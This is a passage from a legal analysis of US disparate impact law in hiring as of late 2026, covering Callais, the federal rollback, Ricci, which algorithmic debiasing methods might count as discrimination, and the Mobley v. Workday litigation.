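The Supreme Court's 6-3 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026 is the strongest recent support for a constitutional challenge. The case concerned Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to prohibit voting practices with discriminatory results. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second majority-Black district. After the state added one, other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination.

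Justice Alito's majority opinion held that complying with Section 2 can justify using race to draw districts, but only where Section 2, properly read, requires it. On the majority's reading, a state is liable only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Section 2 therefore had not required Louisiana to draw the second district, so the state's map was unconstitutional.

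The majority also changed what voters must prove. They must offer an alternative map, drawn without using race as a criterion, that meets all the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones. They must also show that party doesn't explain racial differences in voting. Evidence of past discrimination and its lingering effects counts for much less than evidence of present-day intentional discrimination.

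Ms. Magazine (2026) reported that Justice Elena Kagan read parts of her dissent aloud. She argued that a state could now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power" without legal consequence. The National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* quotes passages in which she rejected the majority's description of its changes as mere updates and wrote that they "eviscerate the law". Banks and colleagues quote her central charge, that the majority turned the test of effects Congress had ordered into a test of purpose.

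Five weeks later, on 2 June, the Supreme Court majority in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026) let Alabama use a congressional map that a lower court had blocked. The order's opening sentence describes *Callais* as having resolved a tension between "our colorblind Constitution" and claims of vote dilution. The majority decided only that Alabama was likely to win its appeal and could use the map in the meantime.

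After an 11-day trial with 51 witnesses, the lower court had found that Alabama discriminated on purpose. The majority thought the lower court had failed to presume the legislature's good faith. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Jackson, thought the evidence of purpose was more than plausible. Private employers don't get the same presumption as legislatures, but the order suggests that proving intent won't be an easy substitute for proving effects.

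Both decisions concern voting, and neither changes Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. One argument in *Callais* also doesn't carry over well to private employers. The majority reasoned that Congress passed the Voting Rights Act to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which prohibits only purposeful discrimination, so Congress couldn't use that power to ban mere effects. For private employers, Title VII rests mainly on Congress's power over interstate commerce, which has no such limit. The majority's other argument, that a statute may not push people into racial decisions the Constitution forbids, could apply to employment. Banks and colleagues observe that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was perhaps the clearest instruction Congress ever gave to attend to racial effects, so they doubt that vaguer statutes will fare better.

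### The federal retreat

Before either decision, on 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It required the Justice Department, the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission, and the housing and consumer finance regulators to review their pending cases. It also called for an assessment of whether federal law could override state rules on disparate impact. A companion order on school discipline withdrew guidance that, according to Banks and colleagues, had encouraged schools to collect data on punishments by race and look for signs of discrimination.

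In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. The workers who had filed them got letters allowing them to sue on their own.

On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the part of its Title VI regulations that prohibited unequal effects. Individuals hadn't been able to enforce that part since *Sandoval*, so the repeal left nobody who could. The repeal covers bodies that receive money from the department, including many police forces and courts, so it removed one of the few federal rules about the results of policing and bail software.

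In credit, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 12 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the Act creates no disparate impact liability. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this. Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Court allowed in *Inclusive Communities*, but the borrowers in Coots and colleagues' study took out personal loans and would have had to rely mainly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

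The EEOC made most of its changes after the same office issued an opinion on Title VII on 9 June 2026. The commission voted on 29 June to withdraw its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 July, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). Title VII protects an employer that relies in good faith on the agency's written interpretation, and those guidelines were the interpretation that covered affirmative action plans. Employers have lost that protection for such plans, though they can still cite *Weber* and *Johnson*.

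On 28 October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records, which had warned employers that screening people by arrests or convictions could have an unlawful disparate impact. In July the EEOC (2026) had also proposed to stop collecting the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex, and in December the commissioners approved the change by two votes to one (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). The agency had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to notice when a new hiring model changes who a company hires.

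By early December 2026, the EEOC had not issued a final rule withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The agency's agenda had projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even a final rule would leave the other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. One of them, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

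### Three limits on Title VII

The legal basis for much of this is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argued that the EEOC's interpretation of the statute is unconstitutional and that the statute itself is constitutional only with three limits, one for each step of a lawsuit.

At the first step, workers would have to show, from their first filing onwards, that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. This is the least novel of the three, since *Wards Cove* and *Inclusive Communities* both require proof of causation. It could still matter a great deal for AI, because an employer might argue that unequal schooling caused group B's low scores and that the model only recorded it. Unequal schooling also lay behind the disparity in *Griggs*,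 where the Court still held the company responsible for using a diploma rule.

At the second step, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that ordinary requirements pass, and its examples include aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which makes the employer prove its justification. Congress said in the Act that it was restoring the meaning "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove*, and even *Wards Cove* did not accept an insubstantial justification.

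At the third step, a worker would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, including on cost. If that were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. The office takes part of this standard from *Callais*, where an alternative map had to serve the state's goals "just as well". It also cites *Wards Cove*, although the 1991 Act requires courts to define an alternative practice by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. Four Justices had used similar language about cost in 1988, which gives the office some support from before that date.

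For the screening model, the second limit would decide most cases. Almost any model trained on past performance is helpful to some degree, so the employer would nearly always meet that requirement. The applicant would then need another model with the same accuracy and cost but a smaller gap. Such a model may exist. The majority in *Callais* remarked that computers now make it easy to find a map that meets a state's goals with greater racial balance, if there is one, and computers can search through models just as easily. But if courts also borrowed the rule against using race to draw the alternative, an applicant's expert could measure a model's racial results but not train a model to improve them.

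Executive agencies normally follow the office's opinions, but courts don't have to. As Banks and colleagues stress, the opinion cannot repeal the 1991 Act or overrule *Griggs*. It also does not stop a worker from suing. The office left age discrimination aside because the Constitution doesn't treat age as a suspect classification like race. This dispute therefore doesn't affect age claims, such as the one in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software. Sex is more awkward because Title VII uses the same words for sex as for race. The office's limits would therefore apply to both, even though its constitutional argument draws mainly on the strict rules for race.

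### Does the rule force employers to count by race?

The opinion's whole argument depends on the claim that disparate impact pushes employers into racial discrimination. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, nearly every qualification has an unequal effect on some group. An employer that does nothing risks a lawsuit, and validating a test is slow and expensive. Its cheapest protection is to track results by race and adjust its decisions until the numbers look right. The Constitution doesn't let the government order employers to discriminate by race, so the office concludes that the government can't pressure them to do so either. The office's main example is New Haven, which threw out its firefighters' exam for fear of a disparate impact suit.

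An employer that has selected 380 people from group B and knows that 400 would satisfy the four-fifths rule may be tempted to select 20 more without asking why the gap arose.

But the statute gives that employer other ways to comply. It can show that its model works, or switch to one that works as well with a smaller gap. A company that drops a pointless diploma rule drops it for applicants of every race, and no one loses a job they were better qualified for. Title VII also expressly does not require preferences to correct an imbalance, and the office itself quotes that clause. If validation costs too much, the obvious remedy is a simpler form of validation, which the government could provide without lowering the standard of proof to plausibility.

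There is also little evidence of how many employers respond with quotas. Banks and colleagues note that few disparate impact cases are brought today, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit is not strong enough to dictate hiring across the country, though cautious employers may still act on it. On balance, the office has shown that the rule gives employers a reason to look at racial results and that some will go on to discriminate, but not that the rule compels them to.

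Whether looking is objectionable depends on one's starting principle. The office holds that a neutral change made to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group it disadvantages. On that view, even replacing the diploma rule is suspect if the employer did it to hire more Black workers, and a rule that encourages such changes is inherently unconstitutional. Kennedy's opinion in *Inclusive Communities* supports the opposite view, and the Court has not overruled it.

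The office's solution is to treat disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent. It reads *Griggs* the same way, noting that Duke Power introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. The timing was reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and wrote that this did not excuse it. The office also quotes Primus's 2003 article in support, although Primus warned against settling for this reading.

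The two sides also disagree about who can sue. Primus wrote in 2003 that the doctrine did not allow challenges to practices that disadvantaged historically dominant groups. The office replies that the rule must protect white workers and men equally, and its argument is the stronger one after *Ames*, although that case was about disparate treatment. If the office is right, group A could challenge a model that favours applicants from poor schools, unless the employer could justify the model on business grounds. Disparate impact would then protect every group from unjustified barriers, which differs from a rule against subordination.

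For AI, the choice of purpose matters more than any of the three limits. Banks and colleagues argue that a test of intent becomes unworkable when a complex model produces the disparity, because nobody involved may have wanted or even understood it. A rule against only bad motives would then rarely apply to the systems most likely to reproduce old inequalities on a large scale.

### States that keep the rule

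Employers in several states face the same duty under state law, whatever the EEOC does. In California, the civil rights regulator's rules on automated hiring systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on unjustified unequal effects to these systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. An employer that never measured group outcomes would satisfy a strict reading of anti-classification, but its opponent in a California case could use the lack of testing as evidence against it.

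New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, within a week of the Justice Department's repeal. The rules cover employment, housing and lending, and explicitly address automated decision tools.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers based on a protected characteristic, whatever the employer intended. It also bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for such a characteristic, so it restricts a model's inputs as well as its results. The amendment doesn't state a business necessity defence, which leaves courts to decide whether a predictive but unequal model is lawful. A 2003 Illinois statute lets people sue state and local governments over policies with unequal racial effects. It fills the gap left by *Sandoval* and could apply to a county's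 risk scores.

Title VII leaves such state laws in place unless they require or permit something it forbids. An employer that changes its model to comply with California law may therefore have to defend the change against a federal claim of disparate treatment. The Equal Protection Clause also binds the states directly, so if the Supreme Court ever held that disparate impact liability pressures employers into unlawful racial decisions, state disparate impact laws would be open to the same constitutional challenge.

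## Which bias-reduction steps would US law treat as discrimination?

An employer that finds unequal results in its hiring model will usually try to fix the model, and people disadvantaged by the fix may sue for disparate treatment. As of December 2026, measuring a model's results by race and improving its data carry little legal risk, while giving each race its own cutoff is unlawful in nearly every case. No Supreme Court decision covers the methods in between, and the closest precedent concerns a firefighter exam.

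### The New Haven exams

The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took in 2003. These were the numbers who passed:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

All the minority pass rates were below 60% of the white rate, so the exams failed the four-fifths rule. The city also had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers left on the list. It could consider only ten people, all white, for eight lieutenant vacancies, and seven white and two Hispanic candidates for seven captain vacancies. The city's civil service board split two to two on whether to accept the results, so nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

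The city replied that it had feared a disparate impact suit. The Court held, by five votes to four, that rejecting the results because the top scorers were white was disparate treatment, however good the city's intentions. The firefighters argued mainly that fear of disparate impact liability could never excuse such a decision, while the city argued that good faith should be enough. The Court chose a standard in between, requiring an employer to have "a strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it didn't act.

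Unequal pass rates alone didn't meet that standard. The city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. Its consultants had interviewed officers, ridden along with them on duty and taken the questions from material the department had approved. The city never asked for the technical report on the exams that its contract provided for.

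The Court did not object to employers paying attention to race when they design a test. It wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. New Haven's consultants had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when they studied the job, and two of the three assessors on every oral exam panel were minorities. The majority opinion described this process as open and fair.

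Ricci v. DeStefano left open whether a public employer might violate equal protection even with a strong basis in evidence for expecting disparate impact liability. Justice Scalia joined the opinion but wrote that it only postponed "the evil day" when the Court would have to decide whether Title VII's disparate impact rules are constitutional. He also doubted that acting at the design stage makes a difference, arguing that an employer that designs its hiring practices to reach a racial quota still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". Developers do most of their work on a model at the design stage, so his argument would apply to much of what they do to reduce bias.

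Legal scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* limits changes to a model already in use. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on having them read onto tape, and studied up to 13 hours a day. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim concludes that the case has little relevance to most decisions to change or abandon a model, because people whose résumés go through a screening model have rarely prepared for it. She is probably right about future applicants. But the Court found disparate treatment before it discussed anyone's preparation. An employer that scores its applicants, dislikes the racial make-up of the list and rescores the same people with another model would be acting much as New Haven did.

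### The ban on adjusting test scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, prohibits adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs for them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to how the Labor Department scored the General Aptitude Test Battery, which public employment offices used to refer people to jobs. The department had converted each raw score into a percentile within the test-taker's own racial group. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the example of a raw score of 300, which might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd.

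Congress didn't define "employment related test", so it is unclear whether a model's output is one. Bent argues that it isn't. Elsewhere in Title VII, Congress used the broader term "employment practice". In the Americans with Disabilities Act, it listed "employment tests or other selection criteria", which suggests that tests are only one kind of criterion. The 1991 debates were about ability tests. Bent compares using a model to looking at school grades, which help predict performance but are not a test the employer gives.

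Kim is more cautious, writing that a model might fall outside the ban if it relies on historical data, such as a résumé, and doesn't measure how people respond to set tasks. On that reasoning, a model that scores a timed game or a recorded interview would be a test. Bent's textual argument could appeal to the present Court, but an employer would gain little if the Court accepted it. Separate cutoffs by race would still be disparate treatment under Title VII's main prohibition, so the employer would need a remedial plan that satisfies *Weber* and *Johnson*. If the model is a test, even a valid plan is no defence under a 2006 federal appeals court ruling.

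*Ricci* also extended the ban to some rules that treat everyone alike. New Haven argued that it could have rounded scores to the nearest whole number and treated equal scores as ties, which would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for promotion. The Supreme Court said that adopting this method after seeing the results, to raise minority scores, would have violated section 703(l), and that changing the weights of the written and oral exams from 60/40 to 30/70 could well have done so too. An employer that retunes a hiring model after seeing applicants' scores therefore can't defend the change just by showing that it applies the same formula to everyone.

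Courts have allowed an exception for sex. According to Bent, they have upheld fitness tests that require, for example, thirty push-ups from men and fourteen from women, reasoning that the two standards are equally demanding.

### Seven steps, from least to most exposed

The table ranks, by legal risk, the steps a developer can take to reduce racial bias. The last column contains predictions based on precedent, because courts have barely begun to rule on these methods.

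| Step | Who uses group membership, and when | Does an applicant's result depend on the applicant's own group? | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure disparities | Auditors, on test data or past decisions | No | Not discrimination |
| Collect better data | Developers, before training | No | Not discrimination |
| Change the predicted target | Developers, when they define the task | No | Not discrimination if the new target is a better measure |
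| Search among similarly accurate models | Developers, when they compare trained models | No | Probably lawful before use, but disputed |
| Reweight training data | Developers, when they prepare past records | No | Unsettled |
| Add a fairness constraint | The software, throughout training | Not directly, but proxies may stand in for it | Unsettled, and probably disparate treatment if the aim is equal selection rates |
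| Set group-specific cutoffs | The employer's system, at each decision | Yes | Disparate treatment |

Kim cites a 2000 federal trial court decision that rejected a challenge to the census's race question because collecting information about race differs from using it to classify people. Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) makes the same distinction. An audit that measures results by race can still provide evidence of why an employer took its next step. New Haven's officials gave the board lists of scores by race and based their arguments on them, and this record proved why the city had acted.

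**Better data.** Suppose that supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. If developers delete the ratings from the training data, some white applicants lose an advantage, but Kim argues that they were never entitled to it. Developers can also collect more records from a group that is underrepresented in the data. Kim compares such measures to wider recruitment. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a man who lost a post to a woman after his employer had advertised nationally to attract diverse applicants. The court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people is not a legal injury.

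**A new target.** Kim's example is a health care model that chose patients for extra help. Its designers used medical spending as a measure of medical need, but Black patients use less care than equally sick white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the model to predict chronic conditions, it remained about as accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially. The original designers had measured the wrong thing, so they would have had good reason to change the target even if race had never come up.

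**Reweighting.** One published method counts some past records more heavily than others, so that group membership no longer predicts success in the training data. Each record gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

Suppose the employer has records of 1,000 past employees from each group, and that 500 in group A and 300 in group B did well. Each successful employee from group B then counts as 1.33 people and each from group A as 0.8, which gives both groups a weighted total of 400 successes. The employees in the records lose nothing, and the finished model never receives an applicant's group. But weighting the records this way assumes that the groups should succeed equally often. This corrects the records if biased ratings produced the gap, but otherwise it looks like a step towards equal selection rates for their own sake. Weights that only make up for a shortage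 of group B records are easier to defend.

**A fairness constraint.** Developers can have the software minimise

prediction error + λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|,

where λ sets how much accuracy they will give up to narrow the gap. Bent thinks this is disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it, because a person has deliberately instructed the software to take race into account. Kim calls the law quite uncertain and expects the risk to grow the more a model seems designed to produce proportional results. Lipton and colleagues' long-haired applicants show what a plaintiff could point to, since a constraint can lead a model to favour people who merely resemble the group it was meant to help.

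Kim, Bent and other scholars largely agree that using separate score cutoffs for different groups counts as disparate treatment, because an applicant from group A can show that someone from group B would have got an interview with the same score.

### Does debiasing need a special justification?

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action and apply strict scrutiny when a public body uses them. They compare the methods to the 20 points that Michigan's undergraduate college gave minority applicants. Using race alongside hundreds of other inputs doesn't help, in their view, because race was only one of Michigan's criteria too. They think methods that use race only in training are safer but still at risk.

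They look for a justification in the government-contracting cases that followed *Croson*, which allow a public body to use numerical preferences if it has strong evidence that it contributed to past discrimination. The body's developers would estimate how much that discrimination lowered a group's scores and correct the scores by that amount. For example, if a university found that its preference for alumni's children had lowered minority applicants' scores by an average of 20 points, it might be able to justify a 20-point adjustment.

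This remedial route survived *SFFA*, but it is narrow. Ho and Xiang note that a federal appeals court struck down the Defense Department's price adjustment for minority contractors because the studies behind it were too weak. They concede that an agency that trains a model on a technology company's data would struggle to show it was itself responsible for the bias. Kim adds that few agencies will volunteer evidence of their own discrimination, because their victims could use it to sue them.

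Kim's main objection to Ho and Xiang is that a court should ask whether a step is discrimination at all before asking whether the developer can justify it. Much debiasing removes an unfair obstacle without classifying any individual by race. Kim also denies that a fairer model departs from some correct one. Any model depends on the developers' choices of data, target, inputs and method, and partly on chance. In experiments Kim cites, removing one person from the training data sometimes changed the result for somebody else. A rejected applicant therefore can't easily prove that a model built without attention to race would have produced a different result.

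According to Bent, a plaintiff who obtains the code and data can test a fairness constraint by deleting it, retraining the model and seeing whether the result changes. This works well if the developers saved everything, including the random settings, but less well for decisions about which data to collect or what to predict, because there is no single line of code to delete. However, a Title VII plaintiff needs to show only that race was a motivating factor, even if it didn't decide the outcome. Uncertainty about what another model would have done therefore protects employers less than Kim suggests.

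Bent concludes that constraints need a justification and finds one in *Weber* and *Johnson*. Part of this argument relied on the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, which have since been withdrawn. The guidelines allowed race-conscious plans where an employer's own analysis found an actual or potential adverse impact.

Hellman and Kim would sometimes allow a model to use race as an input when making decisions. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending well for white defendants but poorly for Black ones. A model that uses race can weight housing differently for each group, which makes it more accurate for both. Kim argues that this isn't disparate treatment, because nobody gains or loses because of race alone. According to Kim, Hellman thinks claims that the law generally bans using race in algorithms are overstated.

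The precedents are mostly against adjusting predictions by race or sex, even when doing so makes them more accurate. Ho and Xiang cite cases in which the Supreme Court refused to let pension plans charge women more, or pay them less, because women live longer on average, even though the statistics were accurate. Bent's article opens with a city that weights a written exam at 75% for white firefighters and 25% for others because that predicts performance best. Even Bent thinks this would violate Title VII. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court described the test for causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Kim objects that this test was meant for human decision-makers, but it is easier to run on software than on a person. Kim's argument is convincing for choices about which data to use and what to predict, but much weaker for a model whose answer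 changes when someone edits the applicant's race.

### Is helping group B the same as acting against group A?

The leading definition of discriminatory purpose comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who had scored well on the exams, kept losing jobs to men with lower scores. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the state had wanted to help veterans, even though the state knew how the law would affect women. The Court held that a decision-maker has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

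An employer that uses a blind model while knowing that it excludes group B therefore has no discriminatory purpose. The test is harder to apply to an employer that replaces the model to interview more people from group B. Group A's losses are arguably a side effect of including others, as women's losses were in *Feeney*. The opposing view is that when places are limited, giving more to one race *is* taking them from another. In *Ricci*, Scalia cited *Feeney* for the point that decisions made because of racial outcomes are discriminatory. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel similarly treated a neutral change made to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination.

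Lower courts faced the question in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. In 2020 a Virginia school board dropped the entrance exam for a selective science high school and set aside places for the best students at each middle school. Evaluators didn't know applicants' race. The share of offers going to Asian American applicants fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, partly because Asian American applicants still succeeded more often than applicants overall. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented and argued that the appeals court should have compared Asian American applicants' results with their results under the old policy.

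Suppose the screening employer's old model selected 500 people from group A and 225 from group B, out of 1,000 each, and its new one selects 450 and 300. Under the appeals court's comparison, group A has no claim because its selection rate is still higher than group B's. Alito's comparison is with the old model's results, so it counts group A's loss of 50 places. That comparison requires an earlier policy, which an employer building its first model doesn't have. Kim's point that no correct model exists is therefore stronger for a first model than for a replacement.

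The choice between these views matters most for the methods in the middle of the table. Measuring disparities is lawful under either view because nobody loses anything. Developers who replace a bad target can defend the change even under the 2026 view if their records show that they did it for accuracy. But developers who chose a model, or weights for the training data, to improve group B's numbers would probably win under the appeals court's approach and lose under Alito's. The choice of view doesn't affect separate cutoffs by race, because the employer openly classifies each applicant and a court needn't infer a purpose.

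As a result, the same change can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the developers wrote in their emails. Kim advises them to have substantive reasons for each choice, such as evidence that an input is unreliable or reflects past discrimination. This advice is awkward for supporters of anti-subordination, because developers would have to avoid giving the reason those supporters care about most.

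Bent suggests that developers could pursue a racial goal without using race in the model, by training it to give the same prediction when an applicant's poor, mostly minority neighbourhood is swapped for a rich, mostly white one. Like the Texas plan that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university, the model would not classify anyone by race. Ho and Xiang warn that a court might still consider the developers' purpose. If the court adopted Alito's view, the design would be legally safe only for developers whose real concern was poverty.

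### How a search for a less discriminatory model works

Developers can often build many models that predict about equally well but select different people. They change the inputs, settings or random starting point, train a model each time, and discard any that fall below a minimum accuracy. They then compare demographic groups' selection rates on applicants left out of the training data, and keep the model with the smallest gap.

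Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that because less discriminatory alternatives are so common, companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for them before using a model. Normally the plaintiff has to identify an alternative at the third step of a disparate impact suit, but the company has the data and can search far more cheaply.

Talia Gillis and colleagues developed a more exact method in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). Their software searches for the linear model with the smallest disparity that still meets a lender's performance requirements. It either produces a better model or proves that no linear model can do better on the data. A lender could use that proof in its defence, though a more complex model might still do better.

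The law may treat the two kinds of search differently. Trying many models and comparing their results resembles choosing between exams before anyone sits them, which *Ricci* allows. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a *Ricci*-based claim from a candidate whom Buffalo had passed over after revising its promotion exam. The court held that revising the exam wasn't the kind of race-based action at issue in *Ricci*, even if the city partly wanted more balanced results. Software that directly minimises the disparity uses group membership throughout the calculation, so it is closer to a fairness constraint.

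But a group constraint can lead to the same model as testing neutral methods one after another until one passes the four-fifths rule. Bent points out that the constraint amounts to doing this very quickly. Bent also sees a danger in this comparison, because an employer that searches until it reaches a number can look as if it has a quota. Banks and colleagues fear that the Court's colorblindness will threaten even voluntary efforts of this kind.

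"Equally accurate" models can also differ in how many people they select and what share of those people are suitable. Suppose group B has 300 suitable applicants. One model selects 180 of them and 45 unsuitable people. It makes 165 mistakes because it misses 120 suitable people and selects 45 unsuitable ones. Another model selects 240 suitable and 105 unsuitable people, and it also makes 165 mistakes. If both treat group A identically, they have the same overall accuracy, but the first selects 225 people from group B and the second selects 345. About 70% of the people the second model selects from group B are suitable, compared with 80% for the first. An employer that pays for every interview could reasonably argue that the second model serves its purpose less well.

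A search can also pick a model that tested well by chance. Suppose 100 models would each select 38% of group B in the long run, and developers test each one on 500 applicants. If the results varied independently, the highest observed rate for group B would be about 43%. With group A at 50%, that model would seem to pass the four-fifths rule, although its true ratio is 0.76. Real models overlap in whom they select, so the effect would be smaller, but developers still need fresh data to check the model they choose.

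In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer and colleagues point out that someone who already knows which applicants succeeded can construct a rule that would have been more accurate and more equal for those people, but the rule may fail on new applicants. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model is enough, and that courts will have to judge what was reasonable. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how well a company can search for a less discriminatory model, but describe these limits as weak, so they don't excuse a company from trying.

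A successful search for a less discriminatory model could give an employer the strong basis in evidence that New Haven lacked. Bent doubts that employers can usually meet this standard, because a model trained to predict performance is probably job-related and a fairness constraint makes it less accurate. But the constraint is certain to reduce accuracy only if the original model was the best possible one, and developers rarely know whether it was. If the employer finds another model that works as well on new data and has a smaller gap between groups, it has evidence that keeping the original would expose it to disparate impact liability. That should be enough under *Ricci* for a private employer. A public employer would still face the constitutional question that the Court left open.

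## What has happened when AI systems were challenged in US courts?

US courts have decided very little about discriminatory AI. As of December 2026, the best-known case against hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, has survived several attempts to dismiss it, but no court has ruled on the merits. The advertising and lending cases described here ended in settlements, and Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination before a judge could rule on it. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions about AI, suggests some reasons so few claims get far. Plaintiffs often have to prove intent, which is very hard when an opaque system caused the harm, and individual losses can be too scattered to combine in a class action. Many applicants also never learn that software screened them, according to experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias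 in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

### Suing the software company instead of the employer

Workday sells software that large employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that companies using it had rejected him for more than 100 positions. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

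The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination apply to employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer. But each law defines an employer to include its agents. Mobley argued that Workday was the companies' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. The EEOC, then under the Biden administration, filed a brief supporting him.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, accepted this theory. She reasoned that rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's task, and that a company that takes it over can be liable for how it does it. A spreadsheet that only filters applicants by criteria the employer typed in would be different. Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't alleged that it found workers for its customers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination,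 since knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. That left his claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Lin therefore held that a vendor can be an agent if the facts are as Mobley described them, but did not decide whether Workday is one.

The theory also changes what applicants can prove. A single employer may reject too few people for a disparity to show up clearly, and applicants would have to sue each employer separately. They can test the same software across all of a vendor's customers if they sue the vendor instead.

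In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, covering people aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had declined to recommend since September 2020. This lets the plaintiffs notify those people, who can then choose to join. Workday objected that its customers use the software in different ways. Lin replied that the applicants share one central question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, but Lin did not accept the group's size as a reason to withhold notice. The standard at this stage is lenient, and Workday can ask her to break up the collective later.

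### The 2026 rulings in *Mobley*

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had said so, and Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants. On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled for the plaintiffs, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed bills, and she found the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered persuasive. By then the EEOC had told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact.

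The age claim is outside the constitutional dispute over disparate impact, but it is also easier for an employer to defend against. The employer can justify an age disparity by showing that its practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is a lower standard than business necessity under Title VII.

In the same order Lin dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint didn't explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then amended the complaint to allege that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that fit a course of treatment, all of which are correlated with illness. On 22 June Lin allowed this claim to proceed. A court has therefore accepted that a plaintiff can challenge a hiring model for using proxies, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the model used them.

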